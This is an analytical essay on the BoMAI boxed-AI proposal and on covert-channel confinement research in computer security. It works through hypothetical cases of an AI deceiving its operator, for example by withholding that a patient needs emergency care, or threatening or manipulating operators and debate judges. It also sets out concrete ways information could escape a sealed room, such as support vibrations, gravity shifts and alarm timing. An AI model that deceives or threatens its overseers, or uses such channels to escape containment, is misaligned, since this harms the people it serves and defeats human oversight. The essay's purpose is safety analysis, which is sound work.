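An operator can serve the AI unknowingly, by believing a wrong answer and rewarding it. The operator can also try to get a message through the walls during the episode, or leave normally and then carry out a plan for the AI.

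| What the operator does | Does the sealed room help? | Does the agent's lack of motive help? |
|---|---|---|
| Believes a wrong answer and rewards it | No, because nothing has to leave the room | No, because the AI collects the reward within the episode |
| Tries to signal during the episode | Yes, except for the few bits that the design lets through | Yes, if nothing can come back in time to raise the reward |
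| Carries out a plan after leaving | No, because the door is open | Only if the AI would have had to devise the plan for its effects outside |

The operator may have a motive to get information out even though the AI has none. An operator who had become devoted to the AI might try to tell the world about it, though the AI would gain nothing. The walls have to stop this person too, so the builders must design them around what an operator could do, regardless of what the builders believe about the AI's aims.

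If the operator leaves with a plan, the seal has only delayed the information. Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per character, so the 100 long answers contain about 100,000 bits. An operator who remembers only a small part of what they read could carry out thousands of bits in the evening, even if the room lets out no more than one bit during the day.

The delay is still useful, because a myopic AI doesn't plan beyond its last reward. The conversation could still have unplanned effects on the operator. Cohen found it plausible that the agent's search for reward would make operators "devoted" to it. But he pointed out that most people with an unusual motive cannot take over the world, and that BoMAI has no incentive to teach them how.

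A devoted operator could do damage with much less power than that, for instance by asking the builders to relax the rules. Another commenter worried that the system's owners would have a strong incentive to switch off the safety measures and use the AI continuously in the real world. Cohen replied that they wouldn't if they believed it would wipe out humanity. His reply is reasonable for owners who have never interacted with the AI, but people who have spent months in the room with it may no longer believe it is dangerous.

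### "Do I need emergency treatment?"

In Wei Dai's medical example, a room can work perfectly and still harm the operator inside. The operator describes some symptoms and asks the AI whether they need emergency treatment. The symptoms do need it, but if the AI says so, the operator will open the door and the AI will get a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

Suppose the episode has 100 steps and the operator gives a reward of 0.9 for every step they spend in the room, whichever answer they hear. The AI's total reward then depends on when the operator asks.

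| Step at which the operator asks | Total if the AI answers "yes" and they leave | Total if it answers "no" and they stay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 45 | 90 |
| 95 | 85.5 | 90 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 |

At step 10, "no" is the better answer for the AI even if the operator is 90% likely to ignore it and leave immediately. The expected total is then

$$0.1 \times 90 + 0.9 \times 9 = 17.1$$

compared with 9 for the truth. The AI would also answer "no" to a healthy operator, because a "yes" would send them away too. The answer is the same whatever the symptoms, so the operator learns nothing from it.

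The operator could save the question for the last step, when both answers earn the same reward, but someone with chest pain shouldn't wait. Entering a single reward for the whole episode, as Wei Dai proposed, would also remove the penalty for "yes". But the AI would then give whichever answer the patient was likely to rate more highly, and a frightened patient may prefer to hear that nothing is wrong.

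### Learning from wrong answers

Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive its operator. They argue that this isn't dangerous, so the builders can "tinker until it works", as engineers do with today's AI systems. In their example, a convincing solution turns out to be faulty, and a team of operators who now understand the problem better goes in to hear a new proposal. In the next episode, they ask for the best argument that the proposal will fail. If the argument convinces them, they will be even better at judging the proposal.

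This works best when a wrong answer fails quickly and visibly, as a bad cancer treatment might in a laboratory. A commenter gave the example of an AI that recommends building wind farms, which kill so many birds that pests multiply. By the time anyone notices, the episode is long over and nobody can take back the reward. Operators can give similar advice a lower reward in future only if they trace the pests back to the wind farms.

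Wei Dai also objected that the criticism comes from the same source as the proposal. The AI optimises its argument against the proposal to sound convincing, so the team needs another episode to hear what is wrong with the argument, and another to hear what is wrong with that. If every claim has three possible objections and the operators follow them ten levels down, the bottom level alone has

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

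arguments. At one episode a day, hearing them all would take about 160 years.

Cohen agreed that the number grows exponentially. He hoped that the operators wouldn't need to hear everything, because practice would make them better at dismissing bad reasoning than good. Correct reasoning would then become the easiest way to sound convincing. Wei Dai thought the AI might instead go through a large supply of arguments that fool people. He saw no way to find out which would happen without a superintelligent AI to test.

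They also disagreed about whether tinkering is safe. Suppose the builders find that the AI has manipulated an operator, block that method and try again. Wei Dai pointed out that every repetition is another chance to hit on a form of manipulation with catastrophic effects outside. If each new form had a 1% chance of being catastrophic, the chance of meeting at least one in 50 attempts would be

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

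Cohen wasn't persuaded, because nothing in the AI's objective pushes it towards catastrophic forms. That is a reason to think the risk per attempt is much smaller than 1%. If it were one in a million, 50 attempts would carry a total risk of only 0.005%. The case for trial and error therefore depends on a probability that nobody has measured and that the builders would have to guess before the first attempt.

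### Threats the operator cannot check

Fear, like devotion, can compromise an operator. Cohen and colleagues' main answer to the worry about blackmail is that the operator can defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. They add that threatening an existential catastrophe is probably not the AI's most credible option. This is only slightly reassuring, because a smaller threat would earn the AI just as much reward if the operator believed it.

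Doing nothing also fails if the harm is already under way. Suppose the operator took the design for a medicine out of the room last month, and a factory is now making it. The AI says the medicine has a fatal flaw and offers the correction in return for full marks. If the operator does nothing, patients will keep taking the medicine.

BoMAI had no reason to plant such a flaw, because it gave no weight to this month's rewards when it wrote the design. But even if the flaw doesn't exist, the AI benefits if the operator believes it does until the end of the episode. The operator can't visit the factory to check without leaving the room.

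The operator's best defence against threats is probably to leave the room. If operators always leave at the first threat, an AI that makes one at step 10 of a 100-step episode can earn a reward of at most 10 out of a possible 100, and it will learn that threats reduce its reward. This works only if the operator recognises a threat presented as helpful advice and is willing to leave when lives might be at stake.

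### More people in the room

The builders could also put several people in the room. If an answer has to convince three operators, and each has a 10% chance of accepting a false one, the chance that all three accept it is 0.1% if their mistakes are independent. But they read the same text and probably have similar training. An argument that exploits a weakness common to all cancer researchers would work on three of them almost as well as on one.

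Cohen's version avoids some of this by giving the second person a different job. A partition divides the room, and one operator talks to the AI while the other watches for signs of hypnosis. The watcher can only end the episode, and must do so if the first operator tries to communicate with them. Cohen didn't claim this would work the first time, and he put more weight on the builders' ability to improve it after each failure.

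The watcher is harder to manipulate because the AI can reach them only through the first operator's behaviour. They might easily notice a trance, but they are unlikely to catch ordinary deception, because a researcher excited about a false hypothesis looks the same as one excited about a true one. The second body also roughly doubles the energy available for signalling, which the builders would have to include in their limit.

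### Two debaters and one judge

In the debate variant, a second AI argues against the first, and the operator's "yes" or "no" determines which of them earns reward. Cohen and colleagues take the idea from Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed AI debate in 2018. The theory is that convincing but incorrect arguments are rarer when an intelligent opponent is trying to refute them. The debaters also search for objections, and for objections to those objections, so the operator doesn't have to spend thousands of episodes doing so.

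Wei Dai asked what the judge should do if a losing AI debater claims that the other AI is manipulating the judge, and that the judge must stop reading its messages immediately. The claim might be true, and if it is, asking the accused AI for its side would be the wrong thing to do.

Cohen suggested that when one debater accuses the other of manipulating the judge, the judge stop reading and flip coins to give the accuser a 25% chance of winning. This discourages false accusations, since only a debater with less than a 25% chance of winning would gain by making one. But as Wei Dai pointed out, the accused wins the other 75% of the time, so a debater can do well by manipulating the judge and letting its opponent complain.

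Changing the percentage doesn't help. Let $a$ be the accuser's chance of winning, and suppose each side would win an honest debate half the time. A false accusation lowers a debater's chance of winning only if $a$ is less than 1/2. Manipulation that always draws an accusation wins with probability $1-a$, so it lowers the manipulator's chance only if $a$ is more than 1/2. No value meets both conditions, and at exactly 1/2 neither tactic changes a debater's chance of winning.

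Cohen then fell back on what he took to be the main claim behind AI debate, that it is harder to mystify a judge than to expose someone else's attempt to do so. If so, the judge can keep reading and require the accuser to explain what is wrong. Wei Dai replied that this assumes a single message can't take over a person the way it can take over a computer with certain software bugs. If it could, nobody could argue the judge out of the attack while the judge kept reading. Wei Dai hadn't found an argument for the assumption in the 2018 paper, and Cohen had little to add.

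Sealing the room keeps the debaters from seeking power outside, but it brings back the difficulty with the medical question, since both AIs lose if the judge leaves early. The AI arguing for "yes" would have to convince the patient both that they need emergency treatment and that they should stay for the rest of the debate.

### Scoring the operator's predictions

The other variant replaces the operator's reward with a test of what the operator has learned. At the end of each episode, the computer describes a possible event, and the operator enters a credence $c$, the probability they give to its happening. The AI's score is

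$$\log c \text{ if the event happens, and } \log(1-c) \text{ if it does not}$$

The best possible score is 0. Suppose the AI gives the event a 70% chance. Using natural logarithms, it expects a score of about −0.61 if the operator's credence is also 0.7, but −1.39 if it has persuaded the operator to raise that to 0.99. Its expected score is highest when the operator's credence matches its own, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

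This variant is better for the patient. If the event is "a hospital will diagnose a heart attack this week", the AI does best by telling the patient how likely that is, as long as the patient enters a forecast before leaving the room. The variant is less useful for questions that no future event will settle, and it doesn't penalise false beliefs that don't affect the forecast.

However, the score isn't final when the door opens, because it depends on what happens after the operator leaves. An AI that understood this could make an operator more confident that some event will happen and then have them bring it about. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by shaping the agent's beliefs. They give it a log of which earlier events came true, and it predicts how the log will continue as though its own actions had no effect, so it expects no gain from rigging the results.

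The AI's belief that outside events can't change its reward is false whenever something it wrote affects what the operator does later. In the original design, the AI becomes safer as it learns that outside events can't change its reward, but here the designers have to keep it from learning that they can. The box is still necessary, because without it the AI would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

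### How persuasive AI already is

No experiment has tested whether an AI can persuade the operator of a sealed room to serve it, but researchers have measured how well language models change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Training the models to persuade made them as much as 51% more persuasive, and instructing them in how to argue made them as much as 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. BoMAI learns from a signal similar to the one used in persuasion training, since its reward depends on convincing the operator.

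Schoenegger, Salvi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested deception more directly in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. People took a quiz while chatting with a persuader, who was either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a financial incentive to succeed. The model was better at steering them towards both correct and incorrect answers, even though mistakes cost them money. Builders therefore shouldn't rely on human persuaders to test whether an operator can resist the AI, because an operator who resists a human might still be persuaded by the AI.

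There is also evidence that the effects can last after the conversation ends. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. The model was arguing for the truth, so this doesn't show that a false belief would last as long, but an operator could clearly leave the room with a lasting change of belief.

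The participants in these experiments were mostly ordinary members of the public, without the training or warnings an operator in a sealed room would have, which probably made them easier to persuade. But the models date from 2025 or earlier and had one short conversation with each person, whereas BoMAI could learn from thousands of scored exchanges with the same operator. Changing a political opinion or a quiz answer is also very different from secretly tapping out messages for a machine.

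The results matter most for the deceived operator, whom the walls don't protect. They don't show whether a signal could get through the concrete. The builders could test that by locking someone in the room and offering them a large reward for every bit of information they get out. This test doesn't require a persuasive AI or an estimate of how many operators would give in.

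## Why no list of channels can be proved complete

Cohen and colleagues argue that their room would stop vibrations, packets of matter, light and gravitational waves, the four carriers they list. But the requirement is that no information leaves by any route, so the design meets it only if that list is complete.

Engineers can test each carrier on a list by putting a detector outside the room and measuring what arrives. No detector responds to everything, so these tests can't rule out a carrier that isn't on the list.

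### Carriers that nobody has discovered

Cohen raised the problem himself when he first sketched the room in the forum discussion. He wrote that if people ever learned of another way for information to cross space, they would shut BoMAI down or change the room. He added, apparently as reassurance, that if BoMAI made the discovery first, people outside couldn't detect its signals because they wouldn't know such signals existed.

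A critic replied that a signal can have effects without anyone listening for it. It might move matter or feed into a known channel. Cohen agreed and called his afterthought "hasty".

For example, a builder in 1860 would not have listed radio as a channel, although electric sparks, even the small ones from woollen clothes, were already producing radio waves. When Heinrich Hertz demonstrated these waves in the late 1880s, his receiver was a loop of wire with a small gap, and sparks jumped across the gap when the waves arrived. If a source inside the room had been strong enough, a similar loop lying outside in 1860 would also have sparked, producing visible light from a carrier nobody knew about.

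The critic also warned against trying to outsmart a superintelligent AI. Cohen answered that he would be relying on a proof that escape was physically impossible, which didn't feel to him like outsmarting the AI. If escape is impossible, greater intelligence doesn't help, just as even the best chess player in the world can't checkmate a beginner with a lone king.

But chess players know all the rules because people made them up, whereas physicists have to infer theirs. The critic pointed out that people can only prove something impossible under some model of physics, and that a superintelligent AI would quite likely understand physics better than they do. The critic's example was the Alcubierre drive, a hypothetical way of travelling faster than light by bending space. If it turned out to be possible, the AI could use it to break out.

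Cohen accepted the point about models and restated his argument in terms of probability. Let $A$ be the claim that a person or a computer, with limited energy and power and no outside help, can't send information by any carrier missing from the list. Cohen thought $A$ extremely likely for reasonable limits. As long as the room stays within those limits,

$$P(\text{leak by an unlisted carrier}) \le 1 - P(A)$$

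If the builders are 99.9% sure of $A$, this risk is at most one in a thousand. This limit holds for any number of episodes, because the laws of physics are the same in all of them.

The critic is right that a proof about the room can't be more certain than the physics it assumes. But the AI's knowledge of physics doesn't affect whether $A$ is true. It only makes the AI more likely to find a way out if $A$ is false. The Alcubierre drive is also a weak example, since it would need negative energy on a scale that no computer in a wall could supply.

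Cohen is right that a proof from a probable assumption is still useful, but he gave no figure for the probability and little argument for it. One argument is that ordinary atoms in the operator or the computer would have to affect the new carrier, and the carrier would have to affect ordinary atoms outside. Physicists have measured very precisely how ordinary matter behaves at everyday energies, and an effect strong enough to carry a message would probably have shown up in some of their results. The critic could reply that no experimenter has tried the patterns of current that a superintelligent AI might choose.

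The limit on energy makes $A$ more plausible, because it rules out violent sources such as nuclear reactions, but it doesn't keep a message short. The builders can hide vibrations in noise, but they can't add noise to a carrier they don't know about. If the only noise were the heat of a room-temperature receiver, sending a bit could take as little as $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The 2.9 million joules an operator gives off in eight hours would then be enough for about $10^{27}$ bits.

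The limit also doesn't cover energy that comes from elsewhere. An operator can signal by standing in the way of muons without having to produce them. Astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies that most of the matter in the universe is "dark matter", whose nature nobody knows. If it consists of particles, they are probably streaming through every room on Earth. The evidence so far suggests that an operator would hardly disturb them, which supports $A$, but nobody yet knows exactly how they behave.

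### The support missing from the sketch

Designers can also omit a route that known physics allows, or describe the room correctly and then build something different.

| Failure | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown physics | A carrier that no physicist has discovered | A discovery, by people or by the AI |
| Omission | A well-known effect that the designers forgot | Another designer, or an attempt to build the room or signal out of it |
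| Building fault | A cracked seal, or a gap in the Faraday cage | Inspection and tests of each part |

Cohen's forum sketch of the design surrounds the glass box with a vacuum but includes nothing to hold the box up. He considered only the sound that might cross the imperfect vacuum, not sound that might travel through a support, and he expected so little to get through that the noise needed to hide it would be "almost nothing".

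The published design by Cohen and colleagues adds a solid support, and vibrations become the carrier they find hardest to stop. For the same back-and-forth movement, a steel column carries roughly ten billion times as much sound power per square metre as air at a hundred-thousandth of normal pressure. The sketch had left out this support, which is by far the better route for sound.

The critic asked about the power supply, the cooling and the air, and the two of them even discussed faster-than-light travel, but neither noticed that the box needed legs.

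The sketch already included sound as a carrier but omitted the path it took, so a complete list of carriers would not have exposed the mistake. We can draw a fairly short list of carriers from physics, but the paths depend on how the builders put the room together, and every bolt, hinge and cable may add another.

Particles caused a similar problem. The sketch argued that matter couldn't leave the glass box without letting air into the vacuum, but some particles pass through glass. The paper adds an assumption that the operator can't control any particles they emit, and it also considers an operator who blocks incoming particles. The designers had added all of this, without any new discovery in physics, by February 2020, when an update to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* announced the published version.

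The published list may still be incomplete. It leaves out the ordinary gravitational pull of the operator's body, for example. Suppose the operator weighs 70 kg, and someone has buried a gravimeter, which measures the strength of gravity, 3 metres below them. If the operator steps 1.5 metres to one side, their pull on the instrument changes by about

$$1.5 \times 10^{-10} \text{ m/s}^2$$

No wall blocks gravity, and the most sensitive gravimeters can register changes of around $10^{-11}$ m/s². Tides, air pressure and ground movement would disturb the reading, so the listener would need patience and a very quiet site. If the term "gravitational waves" were stretched to include the operator's gravitational pull, the paper could no longer dismiss them as too weak to detect. Builders who thought of this channel could counter it by keeping the operator in a fixed seat or by moving heavy weights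 at random nearby.

Other omitted channels may be too small for the alarm to detect. *How BoMAI Might fail*, a forum post criticising the published design, suggests that information could leave in tiny amounts of gas, released through a pinhole too slowly to trip the pressure sensors.

### An alarm that can send a message

A safety device can become a channel. Cohen and colleagues don't count the explosion as a way to signal, but in a one-hour episode an operator could send about 11.8 bits by choosing the second at which to break the glass, though this would end the episode.

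The explosion reaches the outside world as sound, light and shaking ground, all of which are on the list of carriers. The designers' calculations of how much can get out still don't account for it, because they limit the energy the operator can produce. The operator only has to break the glass, and the explosive supplies the energy. A kilogram of dynamite releases around 5 million joules, more than the operator's body gives off in an eight-hour day.

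The builders could make the timing less informative by having the alarm erase the computer's memory immediately but set off the explosives only at fixed times. Six possible times in the hour, plus no explosion, give seven outcomes, which can carry at most 2.8 bits. But the glass might then be broken for up to ten minutes before the explosion, and air in the gap could carry the operator's voice to the concrete. With a single fixed time at the end of the hour, the explosion would carry only one bit, but the delay could last almost the whole hour. Restricting the timing channel therefore makes the sound channel worse, which a designer who checked each channel separately could easily miss.

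### Estimating what is missing

Builders can't prove that a list of channels is complete, but they can sometimes estimate how incomplete it is. Biologists count the fish in a pond by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams could use the same method by listing channels separately and comparing their lists. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ channels, and $m$ channels are on both lists, the estimated total is

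$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team lists 40 channels and the other 36, with 30 in common. The estimated total is 48. Together the teams have found 46 different channels, so about two are probably still missing.

This works only if the teams are independent and all the channels are about equally easy to find. If both teams learned from the same textbooks, they will tend to find and miss the same channels, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Two identical lists would give an estimate of zero missing channels, even if both teams had forgotten the support under the glass. A channel that depends on unknown physics would be on no team's list, however many teams took part.

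The builders should therefore choose teams that think differently from one another. A physicist might notice the muons, while a plumber or mechanical engineer would probably notice the support first. The teams should study the finished room as well as the drawings, because a drawing may leave out what the designer forgot.

### The failure that deserves most concern

Omission deserves the most concern. The support and the particles show that it has already happened to this design. An AI could exploit an omission without discovering new physics, because it would only have to understand the room better than the builders did. A room with an omission can also pass every test the builders run, because they choose the tests from their own list.

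Building faults may be more common than omissions from the list. If each of 100 rooms had an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, the chance that at least one room had one would be about 63%. But inspectors know what building faults look like, whereas they can't test for a channel missing from the list. They can measure the seals, check the Faraday cage at each frequency, and repeat the tests before every episode in case a seal has cracked.

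Unknown physics would be the hardest failure to fix, and it would affect all 100 rooms, because a carrier that got through one set of walls would probably get through the rest. But it seems the least likely of the three if the room contains only a person and a modest computer. Cohen's confidence depended on "reasonable" limits on energy and power. A computer that uses 100 kilowatts for eight hours consumes about a thousand times as much energy as the operator gives off in that time, and it can direct that energy far more precisely. If the builders put a computer like that in the wall, or scientific equipment in the room, they should be less sure of $A$.

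The critic would not have accepted any such ranking, holding that an AI that isn't safe with unlimited power isn't safe, "full stop". This may be a good reason to look for an AI that needs no box, but it isn't evidence that this room leaks. BoMAI was also never meant to meet that standard, since its lack of ambition depends on the room.

### If the AI finds the carrier first

Cohen's policy of shutting BoMAI down or changing the room takes effect only once people know about the new carrier. If the AI discovers it first, nobody outside has a reason to act. The critic pointed out this weakness, and Cohen offered no other policy. He maintained only that such carriers were unlikely to exist, and even less likely to be something a person or a computer could generate alone.

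Whether BoMAI would win this race depends partly on what the operator tells it. It has no laboratory and learns about the world only from the text and rewards that the operator enters. If the operator asks only about screenplays, BoMAI may learn very little about undiscovered forces. But a physicist who types in puzzling measurements and asks for an explanation would be giving it the evidence it needs. The physicist might then leave the room, run the experiment that BoMAI proposed and come back with the results. The builders could reduce this risk by keeping some kinds of physics out of the room, but they would lose some of the research that would make BoMAI worth building.

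People might also discover a channel too late for the episode in progress. The published design describes no safe way for people outside to stop the AI. They could let air into the outer vacuum, but that would set off the explosives with the operator inside. A connection for a remote stop signal would be another path through the walls. People outside would probably have to wait for the episode to end, which is a good reason to keep episodes short.

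BoMAI's myopia might help the builders discover an unlisted carrier. A far-sighted AI might keep one secret for later use, but BoMAI gives later episodes no weight. The operator could therefore ask, at the last step of an episode, for the most convincing way to get a signal out of the room. Nothing in BoMAI's objective would make it hide a real carrier. It might invent one if that sounded more convincing, but the operator could take the proposal outside for physicists to test. This would work only for a carrier that BoMAI couldn't use to raise its own reward, since it would already have used one that could.

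## What computer security has learned about confining programs

Computer security researchers have been looking for unlisted channels since the early 1970s, though their aim was to confine ordinary programs rather than AIs. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how someone could run a stranger's program without letting it pass their data to anyone else. He named the stranger's program the "service" and the program that calls it the "customer". For example, a company might run its accounts through a tax program and want to keep the figures from the program's author.

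The service can harm the customer by doing the job badly or by leaking information. If it does the job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence and can use them to claim compensation, but a leak usually leaves no sign. BoMAI's builders face the same problem, because they can't use trial and error to fix leaks they never notice.

### Lampson's list

Lampson gave several examples and sorted them by what each path was for. The last column adds the nearest equivalent in BoMAI's room.

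| Kind of channel | Example from Lampson | Equivalent in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the service writes and its owner reads later | The record that BoMAI keeps from one episode to the next |
| Legitimate | The bill for the service, which its owner has to see | The alarm, which people outside are bound to notice |
| Covert | The service's effect on how fast the computer runs | Vibration in the support under the glass |

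Lampson used "covert" only for paths that nobody intended to carry information. Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too, and call covert channels that work through speed "timing channels".

Lampson credits the example about the computer's speed, and one of the less obvious storage examples, to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. If Lampson had worked alone, his list might have had no covert channel on it, which is some support for having a second team look for channels in BoMAI's room.

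Lampson's simplest rule for confinement, "total isolation", forbids a confined program to call any other program. He thought this impractical. The rule has to cover even the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages files, memory and processor time, because innocent-looking requests to it can leak information, and a program can do very little without it. His next rule, "transitivity", allows a confined program to call another program if that program is either trustworthy or also confined. BoMAI's room applies this rule to a person. The AI depends on an operator whom the builders can't trust, so they confine the operator too.

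BoMAI breaks another of Lampson's rules, that a confined program must keep no memory between calls. A service with a memory could collect one customer's data and pass it to the service's owner on a later call. BoMAI remembers every reply it has received, so a second operator might learn from it what the first one typed. Cohen and colleagues can accept this because their goal is to stop the AI from influencing the outside world during an episode, not to keep the operator's secrets. A company that wanted both would need a separate BoMAI for each group of operators who mustn't share information.

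The supervisor has to be trustworthy, so someone has to find every way it could leak. Lampson wrote that the number of these channels is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and that the designer must list them all and then block each one. But he doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and for the sake of argument he treated his own examples as a complete list. BoMAI's builders also have to find and block every channel, and they may have no rigorous way to confirm that they have found them all.

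Lampson proposed "masking" legitimate and covert channels, meaning that the customer decides in advance what goes into them. If the customer and the vendor agree on a price before the program runs, the bill can't reveal anything about the data. BoMAI's builders could mask the computer's power use in this way. Suppose the computer needs between 200 and 500 watts, depending on the calculation. If extra circuits use the rest to keep the total at 500 watts, it reveals nothing about the calculation. This would waste at most 2.4 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour episode. But the builders can mask only the channels they have thought of, and the extra circuits would have to respond instantly.

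Masking can be resource-intensive, so Lampson suggested a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage: limiting how much information a covert channel can carry. Cohen and colleagues take the same approach when they promise that no more than X bits will get out.

### Ann, Ben and the status line

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, started with what someone on the outside can see instead of listing the ways information could get out. They called the resulting property "noninterference". One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

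Suppose Ann and Ben share a computer. Ann has a private file, and Ben has a counter that goes up by 1 each time he presses a key. Ben presses the key, Ann saves her file, and Ben presses the key again, so his screen shows 2. To check for interference, we delete Ann's command from this history and run it again. Ben's screen still shows 2. If deleting Ann's commands never changes what Ben sees, whatever the history, then Ann doesn't interfere with Ben:

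$$\text{what Ben sees after } w = \text{what Ben sees after } w \text{ without Ann's commands}$$

for every possible sequence of commands $w$.

Now suppose someone adds a status line to Ben's screen that shows the total number of commands the computer has carried out. It shows 3 in the original history and 2 when we delete Ann's command. Ann therefore interferes with Ben, even though the person who added the line never meant to connect them.

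The definition fits BoMAI's room well. The AI and the operator take Ann's place, and everyone outside takes Ben's. Goguen and Meseguer intended their approach to cover systems that include manual work, so the operator's movements can count as commands. A compromised operator needs no special treatment, because the equation has to hold for every sequence of commands, including those only a traitor would choose. The room must therefore ensure that, until the door opens, people outside see exactly what they would have seen if the AI and the operator had done nothing.

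This seems to avoid the need to list channels, but the builders still have to describe what people outside can see. Goguen and Meseguer's model includes a function that gives each user's output. They note that users can presumably get information in other ways outside the system, but they don't try to describe those ways. If BoMAI's builders counted only network traffic as output, a disconnected computer would pass the test even in a room with no walls.

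Goguen and Meseguer divide the work of securing a system into four stages. People work out what security they need, write it down as a formal requirement, build a model of the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. Only the proof is purely mathematical. Cohen's first sketch of the room left out the support under the glass. That mistake was in the model, and a correct proof about the model would not have revealed it.

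### Deciding how much leakage to accept

Noninterference allows no leaks, so a room that lets out even one bit a year fails the test. People who built and bought computers found this standard impractical. In 1975, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that closing covert channels would impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". One idea was to let each program see only a virtual clock that depended on its own activity, but it wasn't clear that this could work, because users can also judge time from outside the system.

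The US Department of Defense chose to tolerate slow covert channels. Its criteria for evaluating secure computers, first published in 1983, include a chapter called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The guideline classes a channel as "high" bandwidth if it can carry more than 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings under the guideline, because removing them could be very costly. It also recommends that a system be able to record the use of any channel that can carry more than one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect a serious leak.

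These rates would be far too high for BoMAI. The table shows how much each would leak in an eight-hour episode, at eight bits per character.

| Rate in bits per second | Status | Characters per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | "High" above this rate | 360,000 |
| 1 | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | 3,600 |
| 0.1 | Worth recording above this rate | 360 |
| 0.002 | Suggested later for encryption keys | 7 |

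The last row comes from Gligor (1993), *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, an official handbook for applying the criteria. Gligor acknowledges that no specific policy justifies the figures of 1 and 0.1, and argues that the right limit depends on what the computer holds. His first example is a collection of 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second takes about 200 seconds to leak one image, so in an hour it would leak less than 0.2% of the collection. His second example is a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks the whole key in under 11 minutes.

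A leak from BoMAI would be more like the key than the images, because a helper outside might need only a short instruction. Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, argue that a channel's capacity isn't enough to measure the danger, and they propose adding a "small message criterion". Cohen and colleagues' limit of X bits per episode is therefore more useful than a limit on the rate, which allows a longer message in a longer episode. Moskowitz and Kang also hypothesize that nobody will ever completely eliminate covert channels from many practical high-security systems.

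Gligor's handbook gives three ways to handle a known channel: removing it, reducing its capacity, and deterring people from using it by keeping records. Reducing capacity has sometimes slowed the computer only slightly, by 5 to 6% in one system that made its clocks deliberately imprecise. Records are less useful for BoMAI. They can show that someone used a channel, but not what went through it, since the sender can encrypt the message. They also deter only people who fear getting caught, and an operator devoted to the AI might not care.

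The handbook excludes channels that only administrators or operators can exploit by using trusted software. Gligor considers these channels irrelevant because an organisation has to trust such people anyway, and they have easier ways to leak secrets. BoMAI's builders can't make this exception, since the operator is one of the people the room has to contain.

The handbook covers incoming information as well as leaks. For instance, an untrusted user who can get a signal into an accounts program might influence which cheques it prints. BoMAI's builders also need to check for incoming signals, because the AI gains from sending information out only if something comes back in.

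The US government's catalogue of security controls, which CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces, still includes this kind of analysis. Under the control, developers identify possible covert channels and estimate the most information each could carry. But the control isn't in any of the catalogue's standard baselines, even the one for high-risk systems, so an organisation has to choose to add it.

### When the program is an AI

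Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the confinement problem to AI. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked how to "leakproof" the singularity, meaning how to keep an AI much more intelligent than people from affecting the world outside its enclosure. Yampolskiy defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", reviewed existing solutions and proposed a protocol for stricter confinement. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harmful effects of such an AI while people benefited from its intelligence.

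Lampson's service leaks because its owner wrote it to leak, and the owner knows where to look for the data. An AI might find a channel that no programmer planned, but it would then have to reach someone who wasn't expecting a message. This makes some leaks harder to use, though a devoted operator could solve the problem by agreeing on a code with a friend before entering the room.

The other change is that a persuasive AI's answers can themselves be dangerous. Lampson wanted to keep information from everyone except the customer, who was supposed to receive the answers, and his rules don't protect customers from what they read. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) include "social engineering" alongside information leakage and cyberattacks in their guidelines for building AI containers. BoMAI's room at least keeps the customer from acting on the answers until the episode is over.

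### What a verified operating system would prove

Cohen and colleagues want the computer in the wall to run a formally verified operating system. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do). In 2009, its developers proved that its C code behaves as its specification says. They later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the software that translates the C code into binary.

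In slides from 2013, NICTA, the Australian research organisation behind seL4, announced a proof of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C, the first for any general-purpose kernel. The proof covers "intransitive" noninterference, in which a policy can let Ann affect Carol and Carol affect Ben without letting Ann affect Ben directly. BoMAI's design aims for something similar in the room, where the AI can affect the operator, and the operator can affect the world after the door opens.

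According to seL4's own description, this proof covers all the storage channels within the kernel but no timing channels, which engineers must address by measurement. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the reason. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant information channel, but the document states, "We know this not to be the case." The proof is still valid, but its conclusion applies only to channels in the model. The document adds that such a limit is normal for proofs about information flow, which "can never be absolute".

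In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in widely used processors. Modern processors save time by starting work that may turn out to be unnecessary. If it is, they discard the results, but the work can leave traces that affect how long later operations take. A program can extract secrets by measuring those differences. The seL4 model describes what each instruction does to memory and registers but not how long it takes, so a correct proof from that model could not have ruled out these leaks.

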